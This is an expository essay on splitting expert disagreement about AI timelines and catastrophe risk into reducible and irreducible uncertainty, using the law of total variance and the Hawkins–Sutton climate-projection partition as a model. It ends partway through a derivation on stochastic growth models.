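# Splitting disagreement about AI risk into reducible ignorance and irreducible uncertainty

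## What experts disagree about, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

Forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) depend on when AI will reach a stated level of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, for instance by killing a large share of humanity. Experts' forecasts of the date, called timelines, differ by decades, and their estimates of the probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of this disagreement comes from things that nobody has found out yet but somebody could, so more research can help reduce it. Another part comes from events that no study can reveal ahead of time, which require plans that work under several outcomes. Climate scientists faced a similar spread in their projections of warming and learned to divide it by source. Doing the same for AI requires a few ideas from probability, because people often use the word "uncertainty"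 for several different things without distinguishing them.

### The current range of forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers who answer a survey about once a month. In April and May 2026 its organizers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record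 in earlier forecasting tournaments, expect it in 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Some of the gap between their forecast and the panel's may come from timing, since the panel answered six months earlier. The largest single influence on the November forecast was a new estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

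Definitions also account for some of the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compared forecasts across methods and found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even under one definition, the framing of the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Better definitions would not close the whole gap, because people with similar training who work at the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

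The most recent broad figures on the chance of catastrophe also come from LEAP. The survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI-related event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of such an event by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Views at the extremes are much further apart than these medians. In the institute's earlier *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

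### Probability, chance and ignorance

A 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century is a degree of belief, which is a number from 0% to 100% that expresses how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. It cannot be a frequency, because the century happens only once. Someone with a 10% degree of belief would think it fair to bet $1 for a total return of $10 if the event happens. Two people who know different things can hold different degrees of belief without either of them making a mistake.

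A single number of this kind does not separate two kinds of uncertainty, which CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates with a die whose sides are partly unknown. Suppose that one side shows a star, two sides do not, and you have not seen the other three. You cannot predict the next throw, partly because you do not know what is on the hidden sides. This is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and you could remove it by turning the die over. But even if you looked and found, say, two more stars, you still could not tell which side would land upward. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more looking does not reduce it.

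Suppose you can see three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them shows a star. If you treat each hidden side as equally likely to show a star or not, your probability of rolling a star is 5/12, or about 42%. Someone who has examined every side of a twelve-sided die and found five stars will also say 42%. Seeing the hidden sides could move your estimate anywhere from 17% to 67%, while the other person has nothing left to learn about their die. CSET proposes reporting two numbers to show this difference. Belief counts only the sides known to show stars (1/6), Plausibility counts every side that might (4/6), and the gap between them measures ignorance. An expert who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe may be in either position, and we can't tell which from that figure alone.

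The line between chance and ignorance is less firm than the example of the die suggests. Someone with a fast camera and a good physical model might predict part of the tumble, and that part would turn out to be ignorance rather than chance. The essay *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects definitions from machine learning that contradict one another. It also cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the view that modelers choose which uncertainties to call reducible, to tell others which ones they mean to reduce. A chatbot's uncertainty about the answer is reducible while it can still ask its user a question, and irreducible once it stops asking. Whether all ignorance is reducible in principle is disputed, but in practice the label depends on what people can still find out and how long they have.

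### Disagreement, uncertainty and error

In LEAP's AGI survey, experts also gave years on either side of their central date. The typical expert saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives this century. This range shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. It would be just as wide if every expert had given these same answers.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give both kinds of range for another question, the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The experts disagreed with one another, with the middle half of their central forecasts falling between 9% and 30%. The typical expert was also uncertain, giving 9% and 28% as their own 25th and 75th percentiles. The two ranges are similar only by coincidence, which makes them easy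 to confuse.

Error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so nobody can compute it until the question resolves. For example, in 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, and a quarter of the experts expected 60% or less. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd found the same pattern among more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

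Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they know the answer. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were similar, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public, even though these groups know very different amounts about AI. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so all three groups had forecast for December roughly what existed in May. Averaging their answers would not have helped, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

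The written reasons that LEAP collects show the opposite case, in which people disagree while each is confident. One expert saw wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI, and another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". When two confident people contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which.

Past accuracy does not always show whose forecasts to trust. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours reports that AI experts in a 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, although both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.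 Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, so three years of results do little to resolve their disagreement about extinction risk by 2100.

### Variance and how to divide it

To say how much of a spread is disagreement and how much is uncertainty, one needs a measure of spread that divides cleanly. Variance is such a measure. Take each possible value, find its distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares, giving likelier values more weight. In symbols, for an uncertain date T with E standing for "the average of":

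Var(T) = E[(T − E[T])²]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which has the advantage of being in years and not in squared years.

Now pool several forecasters: pick one at random, and then pick a date according to that person's probabilities. If I stands for the forecaster picked, the law of total variance states that

Var(T) = Var(E[T | I]) + E[Var(T | I)]

The bar means "given". The total variance equals the variance between the forecasters' means, which measures disagreement, plus the average of the variances within each forecaster's distribution, which measures uncertainty.

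Suppose two forecasters each name two equally likely years for the arrival of some AI system.

| Forecaster | Possible years | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 or 2032 | 2030 | 2² = 4 |
| B | 2036 or 2056 | 2046 | 10² = 100 |

The two forecasters' means average 2038, and each lies 8 years from it, so the variance between forecasters is 8² = 64. The average variance within them is (4 + 100) / 2 = 52. The total variance is therefore 116, of which disagreement between the forecasters makes up 55%, and the standard deviation is just under 11 years. Calculating the variance directly from the four years gives the same total. They lie 10, 6, 2 and 18 years from 2038, and the squares of those distances (100, 36, 4 and 324) average 116.

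If A and B shared a mean but each kept the same width, the between term would fall to zero and the total would be 52, reflecting full agreement but a good deal of ignorance. If they kept their means but each became sure to within a year, the total would be 64 + 1 = 65, nearly all of it from disagreement. If the system arrived in 2027, before any of the four years, both would be wrong, and no term in the formula would reflect that error.

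Murphy and colleagues applied this calculation to every LEAP question on which experts could express their uncertainty. Disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty made up 49%. The split varies by question. For AI-assisted work hours, disagreement made up 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in those for 2030, while the standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. For the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement made up 59%.

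These percentages are less reliable than they look. Most experts gave only three points of their distribution, so Murphy and colleagues had to assume a shape for the rest, including the tails. Variance is sensitive to the tails because it squares distances from the mean. In the example above, the year 2056 alone accounts for 70% of the variance. Dates are a further problem because an expert who gives a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century has no year to enter for that 20%.

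### From the size of the spread to its cure

The between term and the within term do not correspond neatly to ignorance and chance. An expert's own wide range includes a lot of uncertainty that the expert knows could be resolved, such as whether current training methods will keep working. Disagreement can also persist between experts who share evidence. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April 2026, two forecasters who work together at the AI Futures Project and publish joint updates still had median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for AI that could replace a company's software engineers. Both medians have since changed.

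Dividing variance by source can still show which questions to investigate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about these effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of its arrival would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

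The law of total variance also applies to evidence. Let I stand for the result of a study instead of a forecaster. The within term is then the variance a person expects to have left after learning the result, and the between term is the variance they expect the study to remove. Suppose someone is 80% sure that current methods suffice for AGI. If they do, this person expects AGI in 2029 or 2031, and if not, in 2040 or 2070, with even odds within each pair. The variance is about 146. A study that settled whether current methods suffice would leave about 46 on average, removing more than two thirds. But if the answer were no, the standard deviation would rise from 12 years to 15. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project, asked whether another year of data should narrow the group's timelines, similarly said that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow, particularly if progress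 turned out slower than expected.

The value of such a study also depends on when it reports. A result that arrives in 2030 would be too late to inform the relevant decisions if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but there would be two decades in which to use it if the median LEAP expert is right. For a given decision, ignorance is reducible only if someone can obtain the evidence before a stated date. Whatever would remain on that date is irreducible for that decision, even if a later generation could resolve it. Dividing a spread of forecasts into the two kinds therefore means estimating which part of it research could remove by that date.

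## How climate scientists divide the spread of their projections

In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) asked to what extent further investment in climate science could reduce the uncertainty in temperature projections. They divided the spread of projections among three sources. Scenario uncertainty arises because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Model uncertainty arises because different climate models produce different amounts of warming from the same emissions. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate, such as the El Niño cycle in the tropical Pacific, and it would leave future temperatures uncertain even if we knew the emissions and had a perfect model.

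### The Hawkins–Sutton method

Hawkins and Sutton started with 45 simulated temperature records from 15 global climate models, each run under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario. The runs came from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centers carry out the same experiments with their own models. Hawkins and Sutton included only models with data for all three scenarios, and they took one run per scenario so that every model was represented equally. The resulting ensemble reflects which centers submitted data and was not designed to cover every plausible response of the climate.

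Each run mixes long-term warming with natural ups and downs. To separate them, Hawkins and Sutton fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a smooth curve that can change direction at most three times, to each run from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and whatever was left over as natural fluctuation. For model m, scenario s and year t:

X(m,s,t) = ref(m,s) + x(m,s,t) + ε(m,s,t)

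X is the simulated temperature, ref is the average of the curve over 1971–2000, x is the smooth change from that average, and ε is the residual, the difference between the run and its curve.

Models that reproduced past warming well then received more weight. By 2000 the world had warmed by about 0.25°C relative to the 1971–2000 average. If x_obs is this observed figure and x_m is the figure that model m simulated, the model's weight is

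w_m = 1 / (x_obs + |x_m − x_obs|)

A model that matched the observed 0.25°C gets a weight of 4, one that warmed by 0.10°C gets 2.5, and one that warmed by 0.50°C gets 2. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives weights W_m that add up to 1. The penalty is mild, since a model with double the observed warming still counts half as much as one that matched it. Hawkins and Sutton found that the weighting made little difference to their results.

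With x̄(s,t) as the weighted mean of the models in scenario s, and x̄(t) as the mean across the three scenarios, the components are:

V = Σ_m W_m × Var over s and t of ε(m,s,t)

M(t) = (1/3) Σ_s Σ_m W_m [x(m,s,t) − x̄(s,t)]²

S(t) = (1/3) Σ_s [x̄(s,t) − x̄(t)]²

Total(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

Internal variability, V, is the average variance of the residuals. Model uncertainty, M, is the variance across models within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. Scenario uncertainty, S, is the variance of the scenario means. The sum of the three follows the same logic as the law of total variance, with scenarios and models in place of forecasters.

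V does not depend on t because Hawkins and Sutton assumed that natural fluctuations stay the same size throughout the century. The square root of V was about 0.12°C for single years. Simulations of the preindustrial climate, which have no warming trend to remove, gave the same figure, and the observed record gave about 0.10°C. For ten-year averages, the models and observations agreed less well, at about 0.05°C and 0.02°C, but a few decades of data are too short a record to measure decade-long fluctuations precisely.

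A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Two equally weighted models project the following warming, in °C, by late in the century:

| | Low emissions | High emissions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The scenario means lie 1°C on either side of 3.0°C, so scenario uncertainty is 1. The models lie 0.5°C from their mean under low emissions and 1°C under high emissions. The squares of these distances are 0.25 and 1, so model uncertainty is their average, 0.625. If natural fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.1°C, internal variability is 0.01. The total is 1.635, of which scenarios make up 61%, models 38% and internal variability less than 1%.

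### How the shares change with time and place

In the real ensemble, the three scenarios gave almost the same global warming until about 2025, because changes in emissions take decades to show up in temperatures. Most of the early spread therefore comes from differences between models and from natural fluctuation, or internal variability. Internal variability stays the same size while the spread from models and scenarios grows, so its share of the total shrinks.

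Hawkins and Sutton repeated the calculation for 180 regions of equal area. For the next decade, internal variability made up 40–60% of the variance in most regions, and more in North Africa and northern Europe. For the fourth decade ahead, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere. It exceeded 70% at high latitudes, where models differ over the feedbacks that amplify warming. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest part over much of the globe, though model uncertainty still dominated near the poles.

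A wide range matters less if the expected change is large, so Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty by the projected warming:

F(t) = 1.65 × √Total(t) / mean warming(t)

F is half the width of a 90% range, divided by the expected change. For global warming since 2000, F was lowest about 40 years ahead, when the warming has outgrown the natural fluctuations but the scenarios have not yet moved far apart. For warming in the British Isles relative to the 1971–2000 average, F was lowest about 65 years ahead, because fluctuations are larger in a small region and the warming takes longer to outgrow them.

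The split also depends on the variable, the region and the date, so a claim that climate uncertainty is mostly of one kind means little without all three. In *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*, Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022) counted days of heat or rain so extreme that they used to occur about once in ten years. For heat, internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty for the next two decades, but by the end of the century models and scenarios each contributed about 40% globally. For heavy rain, internal variability remained the largest source all century, except in some tropical regions such as West Africa.

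### Running the same model many times

The polynomial is the weakest part of the method. A natural swing that lasts for decades looks like part of a trend, so the fitted curve includes it. Because each run has its own swings, the calculation counts differences between those swings as disagreement between models.

In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) used repeated model runs instead of a fitted curve to estimate internal variability. The runs came from large ensembles, in which a research center runs one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Because the climate is chaotic, these small differences grow until each run has its own sequence of warm and cool years. The average of the runs shows how the model responds to emissions, and the variance across the runs gives its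 internal variability at each date, without any assumption that it stays constant. Model uncertainty is the variance between the models' averages. Lehner and colleagues had seven such ensembles of 16 to 100 runs each. Few of them covered more than one emissions scenario, so scenario uncertainty still had to come from the ordinary CMIP runs.

Lehner and colleagues also used the large ensembles to test the original method. They took the runs of a single model, treated each as if it came from a different model, and fitted the polynomials. The true model uncertainty in this test is zero, so any that the method finds is an error. For global temperature, the error peaked around 2020 at about 10% of the total variance (8–20% depending on the model) and fell below 5% by 2040. For temperature in the British Isles, it peaked at between 10% and 50%. Hawkins and Sutton's global results therefore hold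 up well, helped by errors in individual curves partly averaging out across many models. For small regions, their method can greatly overstate the reducible part.

Large ensembles also show that internal variability is itself uncertain. At the start of the century, its share of the variance in global temperature differed by almost 50 percentage points depending on which of the seven models supplied the estimate. Gruber, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models*, give a formal reason to treat the variation between runs as chance. If every run i of a model equals a shared response plus an independent fluctuation with variance σ², the shared part cancels when one run is subtracted from another:

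E[(Y_i − Y_j)²] = 2σ²

Half the average squared difference between runs therefore measures chance alone, as that model represents it. A model with the wrong physics can have fluctuations of the wrong size. Gruber and colleagues checked their estimates for rainfall and evaporation in Spain and Portugal against a reconstruction of past weather, and the main patterns matched.

Many studies still have only one run per model. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections* (2026) divides the spread of projections from 31 pairings of global and regional models, each run once. As a result, the share attributed to models includes some natural fluctuation, even after averaging over ten years.

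Averaging a few runs per model does not remove all the noise, because the average of n runs still contains 1/n of the internal variance. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* that this noise inflates the estimate of model uncertainty. In one of their ensembles, with five runs per model, internal variability in monthly land temperatures was 2.37°C² and model uncertainty was 0.73°C². A fifth of 2.37 is 0.47, so more than half of the apparent disagreement between those models could be leftover internal variability. A statistical correction reduces the estimate but did not change their comparison between ensembles.

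### When the effect of a model depends on the scenario

Hawkins and Sutton assumed that the three sources do not affect one another. In the invented example they do, since the models differ by 1°C under low emissions and by 2°C under high emissions. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011) added an interaction term to account for this in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*. They used analysis of variance, a standard statistical method that compares each result with what the separate averages would predict.

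In the example, model A is on average 0.75°C cooler than the overall mean of 3.0, and the low-emissions scenario is 1°C cooler. Adding these two effects predicts 1.25°C for model A under low emissions, but the table has 1.5°C. The prediction misses by 0.25°C in all four cells, so the interaction is 0.25² = 0.0625. In general, with a dot marking the index that has been averaged over:

I(t) = average over m and s of [x(m,s,t) − x(m,·,t) − x(·,s,t) + x(·,·,t)]²

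Total(t) = V(t) + M(t) + S(t) + I(t)

M(t) now covers only the differences between the models' overall means, which come to 0.75² = 0.5625. Adding the interaction gives the 0.625 produced by the Hawkins–Sutton formula, so the earlier method had counted the interaction as model uncertainty.

Yip and colleagues applied this to 42 runs, two for each combination of seven models and three scenarios. The interaction rose to about 5% of the variance after two decades and stayed there. By the end of the century, it was larger than internal variability. For example, CCSM3, an American model, ran relatively cool under low emissions and relatively warm under high ones.

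When models and emissions interact, how much a better model would help depends on future emissions. In the example, learning which model is right would remove a variance of 0.25 if emissions turn out low and 1 if they turn out high.

When there are few runs, the estimates are also sensitive to which ones are chosen. Some models had more than two runs available, so Yip and colleagues could have chosen their data in 97,200 ways. Another statistician tried them all, and Yip, Ferro and colleagues agreed in *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework'"* that the results depend on the choice.

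The same approach can separate other sources of spread. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) applies it to a simple chaotic system that researchers use as a test case for weather forecasting. The paper attributes the spread to errors in the starting conditions, random differences between versions of the model, and the interaction between the two. It treats internal variability as a fixed property of the system to compare the forecasts against, not as a component of the spread.

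### Which parts research can reduce

Hawkins and Sutton treated model uncertainty as reducible at all dates, through better observations, theory and models. They also treated part of the internal variability as reducible in the near term, so the components do not correspond exactly to ignorance and chance. A forecast that starts from the measured state of the ocean can predict some natural fluctuations. In an experiment at the UK's Met Office, starting this way halved the error variance for global temperature in the first decade. Hawkins and Sutton assumed, for illustration, that this benefit would shrink to nothing after 20 years. In *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, Deser, Lehner and colleagues (2020) describe the limits set by internal variability as irreducible, which is right for the more distant future but too strong for the next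 few years.

Even the reducible part can disappoint. Hawkins and Sutton calculated that cutting internal variability by 20% would reduce the total variance for the next decade by 8–12% in most regions. The standard deviation, which determines how wide a range planners have to prepare for, would fall by only 4–6%. Blanusa and colleagues therefore measure the greatest possible gain from better models in ordinary units:

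Maximum improvement = 1 − √(Total without model uncertainty) / √Total

If model uncertainty makes up 40% of the variance, removing all of it would narrow the range by 1 − √0.6, or about 23%.

Scenario uncertainty is irreducible only from the point of view of climate science, as Lehner and colleagues put it. Measuring clouds or oceans won't reveal what governments will decide about coal, just as studying AI systems won't reveal whether governments will decide to slow AI development. But governments can narrow the uncertainty by making those decisions. Blanusa and colleagues call scenario uncertainty "a curious case" because someone planning emission cuts is partly choosing the scenario.

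Events also narrow the spread. In 2026 climate modelers published seven new scenarios for the next phase of CMIP, and the highest one reaches 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6°C. According to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), the old high-emissions scenarios had assumed growth in coal use and expensive renewable energy, neither of which happened. SEJ's *The Worst Climate Future Is Less Likely* reports that researchers also dropped the most optimistic scenario because they no longer considered it plausible.

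Changing the scenarios changes every share, because the shares add up to 100%. Suppose the high-emissions column in the example becomes 2.25°C for model A and 3.75°C for model B. Scenario uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.25, and its share from 61% to 38%. The share from models rises from 38% to 61%, although nobody has learned anything about how the climate responds to emissions.

The calculation also gives each scenario equal weight, even though the scenarios come without probabilities. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) instead uses a statistical model of population, income and the carbon intensity of the economy to generate 1,000 possible emissions paths. It combines these with 37 climate models, weighted by how well each fitted temperatures from 2016 to 2024. The variance of projected warming by 2100 was 0.14°C².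 Fixing emissions at their median path reduced it to 0.09, and also fixing the climate's response to emissions reduced it to 0.03. The paper attributes 36% of the variance to emissions, 43% to the climate's response and 21% to remaining fluctuations. These shares depend somewhat on which factor is fixed first, because an error in the climate's response has a larger effect when emissions are higher. Jiang and colleagues fixed emissions first, so the emissions share includes this interaction.

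### How far research has narrowed the range

Hawkins and Sutton claim that model uncertainty is reducible, but the stated range for climate sensitivity, the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, did not narrow over 35 years of research. A 1979 report put sensitivity at 1.5–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave the same likely range in the assessment it completed in 2014, as the explainer site Skeptical Science notes.

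Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, argued that there was a mathematical reason for this. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and ice, that produce more warming. If ΔT₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks, then

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

If ΔT₀ is 1.2°C and f is 0.6, doubling carbon dioxide leads to 3°C of warming. Lowering f by 0.1 reduces the warming to 2.4°C, while raising it by 0.1 increases the warming to 4°C, and raising it by 0.2 increases it to 6°C. Equal errors in f therefore have unequal effects, and high values of warming are hard to rule out. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the underlying processes would do little to narrow the range, and especially little to reduce the probability of very large warming.

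*Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) started from the same assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. The example supports that conclusion for the middle of the range. Halving the error in f, from 0.1 to 0.05, narrows the range from 2.4–4.0°C to about 2.7–3.4°C, which is less than half as wide. The formula makes the upper end hard to lower, but it does not prevent progress. Hawkins and Sutton replied to Roe and Baker that limits might exist but that there was no evidence anyone had reached them. They also argued that warming over the next few decades, which matters most for planning, depends less on the long-term sensitivity.

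Climate models disagreed more in CMIP6 than in the previous generation, CMIP5. Lehner and colleagues compared the two generations, and CMIP6 included several models with higher sensitivity. For local temperatures in 2085–2094, model uncertainty made up 45% of the variance on average in CMIP6, against 24% in CMIP5. Part of this difference arose because the CMIP6 scenarios start later and so have less time to diverge, but model uncertainty was also larger in absolute terms. Giving more weight to models that matched the warming observed from 1981 to 2014 brought the two generations closer together. Blanusa and colleagues dropped one model, CanESM5, because its sensitivity was far outside the plausible range and including it made model uncertainty much larger.

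At about the same time, the assessed range narrowed. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) combined knowledge of individual feedbacks, the warming since industrialization and evidence from climates of the distant past. Its 66% range was 2.6–3.9°C, and stayed within 2.3–4.5°C under different assumptions. All three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile with a value below 2°C, and past climates were the strongest evidence against one above 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5–4.0°C, half as wide as before. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2023) describes this as a sudden change after many years in which climate scientists' views had hardly moved.

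The narrowing came from evidence that ruled out some of the models' estimates, even though the newest models disagreed more than the previous ones. It took four decades, too long for anyone in 1979 who needed a better estimate by 2000. Hawkins and Sutton had warned that progress can also widen a range, for instance when scientists discover a process that their models had left out.

### Spread is not skill

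All of these calculations divide the differences between projections. They do not measure error, which determines a forecast's skill. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledged this and noted that the relationship between spread and skill is rarely simple, even in weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their results every day. They thought they had probably underestimated each component, partly because the models left out processes such as changes in how much carbon the land and oceans absorb.

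Researchers can't yet check projections for 2100 directly, so they test their methods on past data. Jiang and colleagues fitted their model to 2016–2024 and used it to reconstruct temperatures from 1961 to 2014. Most of the observed values fell within the predicted ranges. This is encouraging, but the test covers a period with less warming than they project for the rest of the century.

Landsberg and colleagues made a more detailed comparison of five physics-based climate models and five machine-learning models with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The machine-learning models had been trained on ERA5. For each month from 1979 to 2014, they checked where the ERA5 value fell in the distribution of simulated values. If an ensemble has the right spread, a tenth of the ERA5 values should fall in each tenth of its distribution. Too many in the middle mean the spread is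 too wide, and too many at the edges mean it is too narrow.

At least for temperature and air pressure patterns, the physics-based ensemble spread too widely, while the machine-learning ensemble spread somewhat too narrowly but was closer to correct. The machine-learning models differed much less from one another, with about a third as much model uncertainty in land temperatures. But Landsberg and colleagues tested these models against the same record they had all been trained on. When the researchers raised sea temperatures by 2°C, beyond anything in that record, the disagreement between the machine-learning models nearly doubled, and one of them simulated cooling over much of the world's land.

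## Matching the climate components to AI forecasts

Climate scientists can run every model under every emissions scenario and compare the results. AI forecasters have few models that can be run this way, so their ensemble consists mostly of people. Each person combines guesses about policy, technology and luck into a single date or probability. To measure how much each kind of guess contributes to the spread of answers, a survey has to hold some guesses fixed and let the others vary.

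### A counterpart for each component

| Component | Counterpart in AI forecasts | What to hold fixed to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario uncertainty | Choices about investment, chip supply, regulation and deliberate slowdown | One account of how AI develops, averaging over accidents |
| Model uncertainty | Rival accounts of how inputs become abilities and abilities become harm | One path of spending, chips and rules, averaging over accidents |
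| Internal variability | The accidental timing of discoveries, accidents and wars | Both the choices and the account |
| Elicitation noise | Differences due to wording, definitions or carelessness | The person and what they believe |

Elicitation noise does not arise in climate model output, because a simulated temperature does not depend on how a researcher words a question.

Model uncertainty in AI forecasts has two parts. The first is about how computing power, data, money and researchers' work turn into abilities, and the second is about how those abilities lead to harm. Two experts can agree on a timeline, which depends only on the first part, and still disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on both.

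Some surveys already contain questions that isolate one stage. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. Everyone was given the same change in inputs, so differences in their answers reflect different views of what drives progress, plus some noise. Answers varied widely for all five inputs. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. More people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

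Karger and colleagues isolated the second stage for economic effects. Their respondents forecast growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and estimated the probability of each scenario. These scenarios describe what AI can do and are therefore not scenarios in the climate sense. They leave open choices about regulation and adoption, so some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to the effects of AI may be disagreement about policy.

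Published AI scenarios often mix the components. CFG, a European think tank, built a set for policymakers from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. Some factors are choices, such as a binding international agreement to restrict AI development. Others are facts about the technology, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It left out powerful open-weight models (those that anyone can download) without large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, not because this combination was unlikely. That is sensible for planning, but the variance across the scenarios would reflect a mix of choices, technical facts and the team's judgment about which futures were useful to describe.

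Whether an event counts as a choice or an accident also depends on who is using the forecast. A blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would count as an accident for a European regulator and as a choice for the Chinese government. Anyone dividing up the uncertainty in AI forecasts therefore has to name the decision-maker whose choices make up the scenarios.

### AI history runs only once

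Large climate ensembles measure internal variability by restarting one model many times. AI forecasters can't rerun the 2010s to see whether researchers would have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years later than they did. A company can repeat a training run with different random starting values, but this captures only a small part of the luck in AI progress, so forecasters need a proxy to estimate the rest.

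One proxy is a stochastic growth model, in which growth follows a rule plus random shocks. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits one to estimates of the world's total economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without the shocks, output Y grows according to

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows at a faster percentage rate, and the equation reaches infinite output at a finite date. This date differs across simulated histories because each has different shocks, and the median is 2047. Real output cannot become infinite, so the date marks where the model breaks down. The spread of dates is useful for dividing forecasts because every simulated history uses the same model.

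A simpler version shows what such a model contributes. Suppose AI is d doublings short of some level of ability, gains μ doublings a year on average, and receives independent shocks with a standard deviation of σ doublings over one year. The arrival time then has

mean = d/μ  variance = dσ²/μ³

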